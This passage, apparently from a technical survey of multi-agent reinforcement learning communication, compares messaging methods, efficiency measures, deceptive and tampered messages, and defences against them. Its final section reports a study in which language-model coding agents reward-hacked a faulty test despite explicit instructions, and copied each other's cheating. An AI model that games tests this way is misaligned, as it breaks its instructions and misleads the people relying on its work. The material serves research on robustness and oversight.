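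### The SMACv2 comparison

Bae and colleagues compared LMAC with ten other systems on SMACv2, the randomised version of the StarCraft benchmark. Each battle was five against five. The table gives win rates after 3 million training steps, with the standard deviation over five runs:

| Method | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no messages | 61.7 ± 5.4 | 48.4 ± 4.3 | 34.8 ± 4.7 |
| Full sharing of observations | 18.4 ± 1.7 | 16.9 ± 3.1 | 6.8 ± 1.8 |
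| TarMAC | 29.7 ± 2.2 | 22.6 ± 2.1 | 15.5 ± 2.2 |
| SMS | 34.0 ± 3.2 | 27.0 ± 5.8 | 13.5 ± 3.6 |
| MASIA | 54.7 ± 7.0 | 32.4 ± 3.7 | 34.2 ± 2.6 |
| NDQ | 59.2 ± 5.2 | 48.0 ± 4.2 | 38.8 ± 2.9 |
| T2MAC | 61.7 ± 2.5 | 48.2 ± 5.6 | 35.1 ± 3.4 |
| MAIC | 63.8 ± 3.4 | 51.9 ± 2.4 | 38.6 ± 2.8 |
| COLA, inferred consensus | 10.3 ± 9.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.2 ± 0.3 |
| QMIX with the full state | 64.8 ± 2.8 | 56.4 ± 2.3 | 40.1 ± 3.4 |
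| LMAC | 67.9 ± 2.8 | 58.0 ± 4.0 | 42.2 ± 4.4 |

Eight of these methods send messages, but only LMAC and MAIC beat plain QMIX on the terran battles, and MAIC's lead of 2.1 points is smaller than the variation between runs. Even access to the full state added only 3.1 points there, compared with 8.0 on the protoss battles and 5.3 on the zerg battles, so messages have more room to help in the latter two.

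Full sharing made the learning problem harder, and the agents did worse than if they had received nothing. On the terran battles, an observation has 82 numbers and the state has 120. An agent that also receives four teammates' observations has to process 410 numbers, compared with 202 for an agent that also receives the state. Each teammate's observation gives positions relative to that teammate, so the receiver also has to work out where everyone is. These results don't contradict Pynadath and Tambe's theorem that a team with free messages can do no better than to share everything, because the theorem concerns the best possible policies and these agents had only 3 million steps to find theirs.

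LMAC beat QMIX by 6.2 to 9.5 points, a lead that is unlikely to be due to chance in any of the three settings. It beat the full-state version by only 1.6 to 3.1 points, which could be due to chance with five runs per method. If the smaller lead is real, it cannot come from extra information about the world, because the full state already contains that information. Bae and colleagues suggest that LMAC filters out irrelevant features better than a network that receives the raw state.

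Under that explanation, the encoder and its training tasks may matter as much as the messages. Testing LMAC with the same encoder but no messages would separate their effects, but the SMACv2 table doesn't include this comparison.

The methods also ran on different software. Bae and colleagues built LMAC on one code library, took QMIX from another and ran the other methods with their developers' code and default settings. Those defaults may not suit every method on a new benchmark. COLA, in which agents infer a shared description of the situation without exchanging messages, won almost no protoss or zerg battles. It fell so far below plain QMIX that the settings or the training may have been at fault.

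### Tasks that require messages

Bae and colleagues have stronger evidence from StarCraft tasks where success depends heavily on communication. One is the Overseer task. In another, three Banelings have to explode at the same moment to kill a Hydralisk, because a medical unit heals it if there is any delay. On these tasks, the researchers kept LMAC's training system and replaced its messages with those of two other methods:

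| System | Overseer and ten Banelings | Three Banelings against a Hydralisk |
|---|---|---|
| LMAC | 96.2% | 75.2% |
| LMAC with SMS messages | 59.0% | 23.5% |
| LMAC with TarMAC messages | 25.2% | 16.6% |
| SMS | 56.1% | 21.5% |
| TarMAC | 22.5% | 12.1% |

LMAC's training system improved on SMS and TarMAC by only 2 to 4.5 points when it used their messages. With its own messages, it gained at least another 37 points. Most of LMAC's advantage on these two tasks therefore comes from the content of its messages.

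The encoder still has to make good use of that content. LMAC won 82.9% of battles on average across the communication tasks, but only 68.5% with the first, unrevised message program and 66.5% without a training task that penalises the encoder for keeping information that does not survive decoding and re-encoding. The choice of language model mattered less, with averages between 79.8% and 82.9% for the five models tested.

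The results in *T2MAC* depend heavily on the choice of task. On SMACv2, its method came within 0.3 points of QMIX in all three settings. On StarCraft maps chosen to make communication important, *T2MAC* reports a 37.2% performance improvement. Both results could be correct, since even a useful channel cannot help much when agents already have most of the information they need.

An experimenter can also adjust how much a task depends on coordination. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) did this with four agents hunting two moving prey on a 7 × 7 grid. Catching a prey takes at least two agents and earns the team 20 points. If one agent tries alone, the team loses 2, 3 or 4 points, depending on the version of the task. With the smallest penalty, messages did not seem critical. With the two larger penalties, teams without messages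 failed, and only CommNet and the paper's own method, MARC, succeeded.

MARC combines attention with an extra training task. A recurrent network has to predict an agent's next observation o from its previous observations o⁻ and the previous messages m⁻, and the squared error becomes part of the training loss. Pina and colleagues justify this with the inequality

H(o | o⁻) ≥ H(o | o⁻, m⁻)

where H is the remaining uncertainty. The inequality holds for any message, including pure noise, because extra information cannot increase uncertainty on average. It therefore doesn't establish that MARC's messages are informative, and the case for the training task rests on the experiments.

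The hunting results may also reflect a weakness of VDN and QMIX. A larger penalty makes an agent's best action depend more on what its teammates do at the same moment, and both methods handle this dependence poorly even when agents can see everything. The comparison did not include a team with access to the full state, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from missing information. In an easier StarCraft battle, between 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots, MARC's messages helped QMIX learn sooner but did little for VDN.

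### Pruning messages from a trained team

Yuan and colleagues tested how well MAIC works with fewer messages. They trained four methods for 2 million steps on the MMM2 battle and then removed a share of the messages, starting with those that had the lowest values. VBC used its own rule for choosing which messages to drop. The win rates are averages over 1,000 test battles and five seeds:

| Messages removed | MAIC | TMC | NDQ | VBC |
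|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.7% | 85.6% | 72.5% | 59.8% |
| 10% | 96.2% | 85.0% | 35.0% | 60.0% |
| 30% | 96.4% | 83.1% | 27.5% | 59.4% |
| 70% | 96.8% | 81.9% | 18.8% | 59.2% |
| 80% | 97.1% | 79.5% | 19.4% | 58.9% |
| 90% | 96.5% | 78.7% | 7.5% | 57.8% |

The team in this battle has ten agents, so at full communication they exchange 90 messages per step. MAIC won just as often when they exchanged nine messages per step.

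Those nine messages may have contained everything the team needed, or the trained agents may no longer have needed any messages. Removing all of them would distinguish the two explanations, but the test removed at most 90%. MAIC's advantage over QMIX on this map does not distinguish them either, because the messages could have helped mainly during training.

The order of removal also favours a flat curve. Removing a MAIC message with small numbers hardly changes the receiver's action values, whereas removing an NDQ message can change the output of the receiver's network unpredictably. Removing messages at random, or starting with the largest, would be a harder test for MAIC.

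In its developers' tests, NDQ tolerated the loss of 80% of its messages, so it does not always collapse. Those tests used different battles and longer training, and they removed parts of messages rather than whole ones. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ.

### Improvement per message

*T2MAC* puts performance and traffic into one number:

efficiency = performance improvement / communication rate

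The communication rate is the share of possible messages that the agents actually send, here averaged over the learning process. The results come from StarCraft:

| Method | Improvement | Communication rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TarMAC | 17.0% | 100% | 17.0% |
| MAIC | 12.3% | 100% | 12.3% |
| SMS | 27.9% | 66.7% | 41.8% |
| MASIA | 30.2% | 100% | 30.2% |
| T2MAC | 37.2% | 56.0% | 66.4% |

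T2MAC had both the largest improvement and the lowest communication rate, so it leads this table even without the ratio. MAIC ranks last in efficiency because its rate is counted as 100%, even though it has a built-in rule for dropping weak links. If MAIC could keep its 12.3% improvement while sending fewer messages, its efficiency would exceed T2MAC's at any rate below about 18.5%, and would reach 123% at a rate of 10%. The pruning test suggests that MAIC could send this few messages without losing its improvement, but the test used a different map, and MAIC's messages may matter more on maps that require communication.

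Such a ratio also gives high scores to methods that barely communicate and barely improve performance. A method that improved performance by 1% while sending 1% of possible messages would have an efficiency of 100% and rank above T2MAC, although hardly anyone would choose it. Plotting performance against the communication rate avoids this problem because a designer can see which method performs best at the available bandwidth.

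Only part of the improvement comes from messages. SMS was compared with DOP, a method without communication, and the others were compared with QMIX. But T2MAC's Dirichlet distribution improves on QMIX even without messages. The right baseline would have been T2MAC without messages, and the improvement would then have been smaller than 37.2%.

Counting messages also ignores their size. A T2MAC message has one number per action, while a TarMAC message had 48 numbers in most of the original experiments. On a channel with limited capacity, the total amount of data matters more than the number of messages.

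### Information-based measures

Several recent measures look at the content of messages as well as their number. In their 2025 study of the five-car junction, Zhang and colleagues proposed three, each of which uses the team's success rate S:

- The Information Entropy Efficiency Index (IEI) is H / S, where H is the average entropy of a message. Lower is better.
- The Specialisation Efficiency Index (SEI) is ξ / S, where ξ is the average similarity between different agents' messages. Lower is better.
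- The Topology Efficiency Index (TEI) is S / C, where C is the number of messages sent. Higher is better.

Entropy normally measures how unpredictable a message is, which limits how much information it can convey. The IEI uses the word differently. As Zhang, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol*, explain, the calculation turns the absolute sizes of a message's numbers into shares that add up to 1:

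pₖ = |mₖ| / Σⱼ |mⱼ| and H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

This entropy measures how evenly a message's size is spread over its numbers. In the button game, suppose A sends (4, 0, 0, 0) in every round. B learns nothing and is right only half the time, but the entropy is 0 and so is the IEI, which is the best possible score. If A instead sends (1, 1, 1, 1) for left and (−1, −1, −1, −1) for right, B can always choose correctly, but the entropy and the IEI are both 2, so the index ranks this code below the useless one.

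The SEI has a similar weakness. It measures similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for two messages that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Random messages with many components are usually nearly at right angles to each other, so agents that send noise can appear highly specialised.

The measures also disagree with each other. With a second round of messages, the IEI improved for all five methods and the SEI for most of them, even though success per message fell. Zhang and colleagues then returned to one round and added the IEI and SEI to the training loss, so that the agents learned to keep both low. Each cell below gives the success rate, followed by the TEI in units of 10⁻⁷:

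| Method | One round | Two rounds | One round, adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 0.72; 8.8 | 0.99; 6.7 | 0.99; 13.5 |
| GA-Comm | 0.96; 12.4 | 0.95; 6.2 | 0.99; 12.7 |
| TarMAC | 0.79; 8.1 | 0.97; 5.0 | 0.95; 9.9 |
| MAGIC | 0.89; 10.9 | 1.00; 6.6 | 1.00; 12.2 |
| IC3Net | 0.88; 12.4 | 0.88; 6.4 | 1.00; 14.5 |

The adjusted loss raised the success rate of every method without a second round of messages. For a designer with limited bandwidth, this result is more useful than the indices. In some cases, the improvement in TEI adds little information beyond the increase in success rate. For example, MAGIC's success rate and TEI both rose by about 12%, and the two must rise by the same proportion if the number of messages stays the same.

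The 2026 study added only the IEI to the loss, and success rates again rose for most methods, from 0.76 to 0.96 for TarMAC and from 0.74 to 0.90 for CommNet. TarMAC's IEI fell from 7.71 to 6.86, which Zhang and colleagues count as an improvement in communication efficiency. But multiplying the IEI by the success rate gives the entropy, which rose from about 5.9 to 6.6 for TarMAC. Its messages became less compact by this measure, and its IEI fell only because the team succeeded more often. CommNet's entropy fell, from about 5.6 to 5.0.

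The extra loss may therefore help for reasons unrelated to message efficiency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it narrows the range of codes the agents have to search and makes the training signal steadier. Applying a similar penalty to another part of the network would show whether the effect is specific to communication.

Pina and colleagues also use entropy to argue that MARC's extra training task makes messages more precise. In one StarCraft battle, the entropy of an agent's messages was 2.07 without the task and about 1.28 with it. This is differential entropy, a version for continuous numbers that depends on their scale. Halving every number in a message lowers the entropy without removing any information, since the receiver can double them again. MARC's task shrank the range of message values from about ±10 to about ±4, which by itself would lower the entropy by about 0.92, more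 than the observed drop of 0.79. The figures also come from a single episode.

Limiting message size gives more direct evidence of how much information a team needs. Pina and colleagues compressed each message with the discrete cosine transform, a signal-processing method, and the receiving agents got an approximate reconstruction. At 40% compression, a message of ten numbers shrinks to six. Performance fell as compression increased, but the agents could still learn the tasks. Bae and colleagues instead had the language model design shorter messages. LMAC kept most of its performance, although strong compression slowed learning in the task where three Banelings must explode together.

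## Misleading messages: causes, damage and defences

An agent that shares its team's reward gains nothing by deceiving a teammate. If A names the wrong button in the button game, B presses it and both earn 0. Training on a shared reward therefore favours messages that help the receiver.

A message misleads when it makes the receiver's choice worse for the team. The sender may have learned badly, its information may be old or wrong, or the receiver may have learned a different code. In some systems, an agent also has its own goal, or an outsider can alter messages in transit.

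### Mistakes without deception

An agent can send a bad message in a situation that its training hardly covered, and the receiver can misread a good one. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) reports signs of such errors in a study of attacks meant to make teams fail. In one task, three agents with a limited view had to find a particular place on a grid, communicating through RIAL's short learned messages. The researchers altered incoming messages on about a quarter of the steps, and six of their eight attacks increased the average number of agents that reached the place, in one case from 1.85 to 2.43. The agents' policies were therefore not optimal, because a harmful attack should not help a team that already acts as well as possible.

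Delay can turn a correct message into a misleading one. Suppose the correct button stays the same from one round to the next 70% of the time, and A's bit arrives one round late. If B follows the old bit, it is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% without a message and 100% with one that arrives on time. *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two comparisons to judge a delayed message. Here the communication gain is 0.2 and the delay cost is 0.3. If the correct button stayed the same only 40% of the time, a B trained without delays would follow the old bit and do worse than by guessing.

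Gao and colleagues use this measure to train agents that choose partners, send messages with the future in mind and combine messages that arrive late. Under random delays of limited length, these agents did better on average than agents using other communication methods. Wittner describes delay as an important but less studied problem and cites a method by Ikeda and colleagues in which a recurrent memory collects several late messages before the agent acts on them.

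Interference on a digital link mostly makes messages disappear instead of changing them. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains that each packet includes an error-detecting code and that the receiver discards any packet that fails the check. If the link loses each packet with probability p, a run of losses lasts 1 / (1 − p) steps on average, which is 10 steps at p = 0.9. A receiver that keeps using the last message, as TMC's receivers do, may act on information that is ten steps old. When a receiver does get wrong numbers, a faulty sensor or deliberate tampering is a more likely cause than interference.

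Unfamiliar partners can mislead each other even if the channel works perfectly. In the button game, one team may learn to use 0 for left and another to use 0 for right. Each team earns 1 every time, but an A from one team paired with a B from the other earns 0, which is worse than having no channel. Wittner notes that people often find learned codes difficult to interpret, especially in the better-performing systems, so a designer may not notice such a mismatch in advance. An extra training signal that pulls the messages towards natural language could give separately trained agents a common code.

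### One agent with a goal of its own

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when one member of a trained team begins to pursue only its own reward. Their agents moved around a grid with a limited view. They exchanged messages with nearby agents, which could pass the information on. There were three tasks:

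- In coverage, each of six agents earned a reward for every cell it entered that no agent had visited before.
- In split coverage, the same rule applied, but only cells in the right half of the grid counted.
- In path planning, each of sixteen agents earned a reward for every step it spent at its own goal, and no two agents could occupy the same cell.

All agents first trained to maximise the sum of their rewards. The researchers then replaced one of them with an agent that learned to maximise its own reward, while the other agents' networks stayed fixed. One version of this agent could send messages and another could not. Finally, the rest of the team resumed training in its presence. The table gives average returns per agent:

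| | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully cooperative team | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Team with a silent self-interested agent | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| The silent agent itself | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Team with a self-interested agent that sends messages | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| That agent itself | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| The same team after adapting | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |
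| The self-interested agent after the team adapted | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |

Sending messages raised the self-interested agent's return by 112% to 229%. Without messages, its return was lower than that of a member of the cooperative team, so selfishness helped the agent only when it could influence the others. The damage to the team was much larger than the agent's gain. In path planning, the agent's return was 8.6 higher than a cooperative agent's would have been, while each of its fifteen teammates lost 20.2.

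Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained a network to reconstruct an agent's observation from its message. The reconstructions were clearly less accurate for the self-interested agent than for the cooperative ones. This could mean only that the agent had switched to a different code, but its teammates' estimates of which cells were already covered also became false.

The designers had only removed teammates' rewards from the agent's goal, without telling it to deceive anyone. False messages helped it because the agents were competing for the same cells. In another test, where the agents had nothing to compete over, the self-interested agent's messages made no difference to the results.

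Once the team could adapt, it recovered 71% to 90% of its loss, and the self-interested agent ended up with less than it had earned without communication. However, only the team kept learning at this stage, and Blumenkamp and Prorok leave to future work the case in which both sides adapt. The team also had many episodes to adapt to the same deceptive partner, which a deployed team may not get.

### Damage from altered messages

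Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, trained a network to lower a team's reward by altering one agent's outgoing messages, while that agent otherwise acted normally. In a hunting game, the attack lowered the return of a CommNet team by 40%, or by 33% when failed catches carried a penalty. TarMAC's success rate at a small road junction fell from 99.9% to 87.2%. Before training, the attacker changed messages at random, which hardly affected the CommNet team.

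The damage can be much worse. In Standen and colleagues' largest task, up to 20 cars cross four connected junctions. The researchers altered the incoming messages of one car at a time, on about half the steps. When the cars shared their full observations, the most harmful attack raised the average number of collisions from 0.14 to 18.03. With RIAL, in which each car chose between four possible messages, attacks at the same rate raised the average from 0.16 to at most 0.51.

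The small vocabulary had little disadvantage on this task, since both teams had almost no collisions when they were not under attack. But in the navigation task, an average of only 1.85 of the three agents reached the goal with RIAL, compared with 2.7 when the agents shared full observations.

The difference in collisions comes from how easily altered messages changed a car's action. With full observations, the most harmful attack changed the action on 99% of the attacked steps, while with RIAL no attack on this task did so on more than 21%. This may be because the RIAL cars depended less on their messages. A receiver that ignores all messages is safe from false ones, so low damage is an advantage only if the messages also help the team. Removing the messages from both teams would show how much each relied on them.

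The attackers in these tests knew the receivers' networks in full, and the receivers had no defence. Standen and colleagues suggest a simple defence for systems with a fixed vocabulary, in which the receiver replaces any message outside the vocabulary with the nearest valid one. This removes small alterations, but an attacker can still swap one valid message for another, for example by flipping a bit in the button game.

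How a receiver combines messages also affects how much harm a single message can do. CommNet weights all messages equally in an average, but an attacker can skew that average by sending very large numbers. In TarMAC, an attacker can choose a signature that attracts nearly all the attention weight. MAIC's incentive messages are unbounded, so an attacker can do harm by altering a single entry.

### AME: voting over subsets of messages

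*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence against an attacker who can change a limited number of messages in any way, without the receiver knowing which ones. The method, AME (ablated message ensemble), limits the influence of each message by voting. An agent trains to act on k randomly chosen messages at a time. After training, it works out an action for every possible subset of k messages and takes the most common one, or the median if the action is a continuous quantity such as speed.

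Suppose an agent receives five messages:

| Messages in each subset | Number of subsets | Clean subsets with one bad message | Clean subsets with two bad messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 1 |

With subsets of two, the clean subsets have a majority if one message is bad (6 of 10) but not if two are (3 of 10). Single messages still give a clean majority with two bad messages (3 of 5). For n messages, of which b are bad, the condition is

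(n − b choose k) > ½ · (n choose k)

where "n choose k" is the number of different subsets of size k. Single messages always meet this condition if fewer than half of them are bad.

For continuous actions, if most subsets are clean, the median must lie between the lowest and highest values that clean subsets suggest. Sun and colleagues point out that if these are 40 and 50 miles per hour, 45 is probably safe too. But if some clean subsets suggest passing an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a value in between could lead into the obstacle.

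When an agent chooses among discrete actions, having a majority of clean subsets is not enough, because those subsets may vote for different actions. If one of five messages is bad, six of the ten two-message subsets are clean, and they could split their votes evenly among three actions. The four subsets containing the bad message could then all vote for a harmful action, which would win. The winning action therefore needs more votes than there are subsets containing a bad message. It needs at least five of the ten votes if one message is bad, and at least eight if two are. An agent can check the count at every step, as long as it assumes a limit on the number of bad messages.

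If the count is high enough, at least one subset of intact messages supports the chosen action. The agent could therefore have taken this action without an attack, though it may not be the best one. Sun and colleagues prove that the agent's total reward is then no lower than the worst it could get by acting on random subsets of intact messages.

The experiments tested AME with nine agents that searched for food and with ten distributors that managed stocks of goods. Each subset contained two messages. With nine agents, each agent receives eight messages, which form 28 subsets, and 15 of these are clean if two messages are bad. With one or two bad messages, AME earned about the same reward as without an attack. Agents without a defence lost much of their reward and sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages. With three bad messages, the guarantee no longer held, but AME still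 did better than the alternatives.

Larger subsets gave better results without an attack, because each decision used more information, but they gave less protection. Sun and colleagues suggest training policies for several subset sizes and switching to smaller subsets when the danger is greater. A big team can have a very large number of subsets. An agent can then vote over a random sample of them, but the guarantee holds only with high probability.

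### Training under attack and repairing messages

In adversarial training, agents practise against an attacker while they learn. Sun and colleagues trained agents and attackers in turn and found that the agents became no more robust than undefended ones. They attribute this to the attackers being able to change several messages in any way. In the ADMAC experiments, adversarial training did help against the stronger attacks, so its value depends on the attack and the task.

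Xue and colleagues leave the trained agents unchanged and add a filter to the channel. A detector estimates the probability that each message is malicious, and a reconstructor tries to restore suspicious messages to their original form. ADMAC, by contrast, only reduces the weight of suspicious messages. Both parts of the filter learn from examples that record which messages the attacker altered and what they originally contained. The reconstructor also trains on intact messages, so that it does little harm if the detector raises a false alarm.

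With the filter, TarMAC's success rate at the small junction recovered from 87.2% to 96.4%. At a larger junction it rose from 88.8% to 93.2%, but these figures varied by seven or eight points, so the improvement may be due to chance. The filter also restored much of NDQ's performance in two StarCraft tasks, to win rates of about 60% and 55%. Disabling either the detector or the reconstructor made the defence work poorly.

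The reconstructor handles each message separately, so it can recover only information that the altered message still contains. Some information remained in these tests because the attacker mixed a disturbance into the original message. The reconstructor could not recover a message that an attacker had replaced entirely.

An attacker can also learn to get past the filter. When Xue and colleagues kept the filter fixed and retrained the attacker, the CommNet team's return fell by about 30% in the version without penalties and 20% in the version with them. They therefore treat attack and defence as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Their full method, R-MACRL, keeps a collection of attackers and a collection of filters. In each round, it calculates the best mixture for each side, trains a new attacker and a new filter against the other side's mixture, and adds them to the collections.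 In the CommNet and NDQ tasks, the team's return was between 2% and 11% higher with the resulting defence than with a single filter.

Herald, the method of Hu and colleagues, learns how each teammate's internal state usually develops over time. The receiver compares each new message with this expected development and with the messages from other teammates, and rejects it if it does not fit. Herald replaces rejected or lost messages with predictions and attaches a confidence score to each one. It does not change the agents' own networks, and it passes on every message unaltered when the channel has no losses or attacks.

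In StarCraft battles, teams using Herald kept 92.1% of their ideal performance when the link lost 90% of packets, and they were robust to several types of tampering. However, predictions are likely to be worst when a teammate meets something unexpected. A true report of a surprise may also look suspicious, and a false message that fits the usual pattern could pass the check.

### Spreading reliance across links

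Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, counted how often T2MAC's agents used each link and found that 30% of the links carried nearly 70% of the traffic. A team whose communication is this concentrated can fail if an attacker disrupts a few important links.

DMAC trains an adversary to find and cut the team's most important communication links. The adversary is rewarded for lowering the team's performance and for cutting few links, which discourages it from blocking everything. The team then retrains while the adversary cuts these links, so the agents have to find other ways to share the information.

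Ma and colleagues tested the retrained teams against attacks that altered the content of messages. DMAC had trained the agents with cut links but not with altered messages, so these attacks were new to them. The table gives the success rates of T2MAC teams with different defences, for a StarCraft team of nine agents and a traffic task with ten cars.

| Defence | StarCraft, no attack | StarCraft, learned attack | Traffic, no attack | Traffic, learned attack |
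|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 27.8% | 91.7% | 45.8% |
| AME | 82.2% | 37.6% | 91.9% | 50.8% |
| R-MACRL | 80.9% | 33.2% | 90.8% | 47.4% |
| DMAC | 83.7% | 60.4% | 93.8% | 70.4% |

DMAC gave the best results in all four columns, although its StarCraft team's win rate still fell by 23 percentage points under attack. Random messages reduced the undefended StarCraft team's win rate to 32.1%, doing almost as much harm as the learned attack. These attacks could use any valid message, which may be why they did more damage than the random changes in the CommNet test.

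Retraining spread the StarCraft team's messages more evenly across links without increasing their number. Average use per link was 28.4, compared with 28.6 before, but use of the least used link rose from 8.2 to 15.2 and use of the most used link fell from 47.3 to 42.5. In a hunting task, average use rose by about 9%. A team can therefore become less dependent on particular links with little or no extra traffic.

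AME improved the StarCraft result by only 10 points, a much weaker effect than in its developers' own tests. T2MAC's agents choose their partners, so a receiver may often have had too few messages for a useful vote.

### Saving bandwidth removes the spare messages

A receiver needs at least 2b + 1 messages about the same matter to outvote b bad ones, which means three messages to outvote one bad message and five to outvote two. Methods that save bandwidth by sending fewer messages may not leave enough. At the end of the MAIC pruning test, for example, the ten agents exchanged fewer than one message per receiver, which would be too few for a vote.

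Relying on a few trusted partners creates the same problem. It saves bandwidth and keeps out unreliable senders, but if an attacker takes over a trusted partner, the receiver has no other reports to compare with the false one.

Sending more messages does not help if only one agent has the information. In Hallway, no teammate can confirm or correct an agent's report of its position. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team using MAIC combined with AME succeeded in only 5.3% of episodes in one version of Hallway, without any attack. The same table gives no figure for MAIC alone, but MAIC had solved a version of Hallway in its developers' tests. In a StarCraft battle between five Zealots and an Ultralisk, where the agents' views probably overlap more, the same combination won 77.8% of battles without an attack and 60.8% under a mild one.

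Song and colleagues instead put the redundancy inside each message. Their method, Herm, represents each fact as a pattern spread over a long list of numbers, usually up to 256. The patterns for different facts have almost nothing in common, so a pattern remains recognisable even if noise changes many of its numbers. In the same version of Hallway, Herm succeeded every time without an attack and at least 92.7% of the time under the tested attacks. It performed poorly with only 32 numbers per message, so this protection uses bandwidth too. Herm cannot help if the sender's report was false before encoding.

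Like Dempster's rule, voting can also mislead when reports are not independent. If three drones misjudge a position because of the same cloud of smoke, a vote confirms their error even without any tampering.

### When agents copy each other's mistakes

Voting also becomes less reliable if bad behaviour spreads from one sender to others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of spread in language-model agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to satisfy a test, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

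Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The shared code really did pass the test, so it was not a false report. It gave other agents a method that worked, and the label "accepted" suggested that they were allowed to use it. Rejecting the cheat only partly helped. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. An honest agent's warning in the team chat was more effective when the cheat had no label, with 20% of agents cheating after the warning, compared with 82% when the record showed the cheat as accepted.

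Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12%. Overall, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A vote over one message from each of six neighbours can withstand two bad messages, but if two neighbours copy a bad message from a third, half of the messages are bad.

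How far the behaviour spreads depends on the model and the task. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. All 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.
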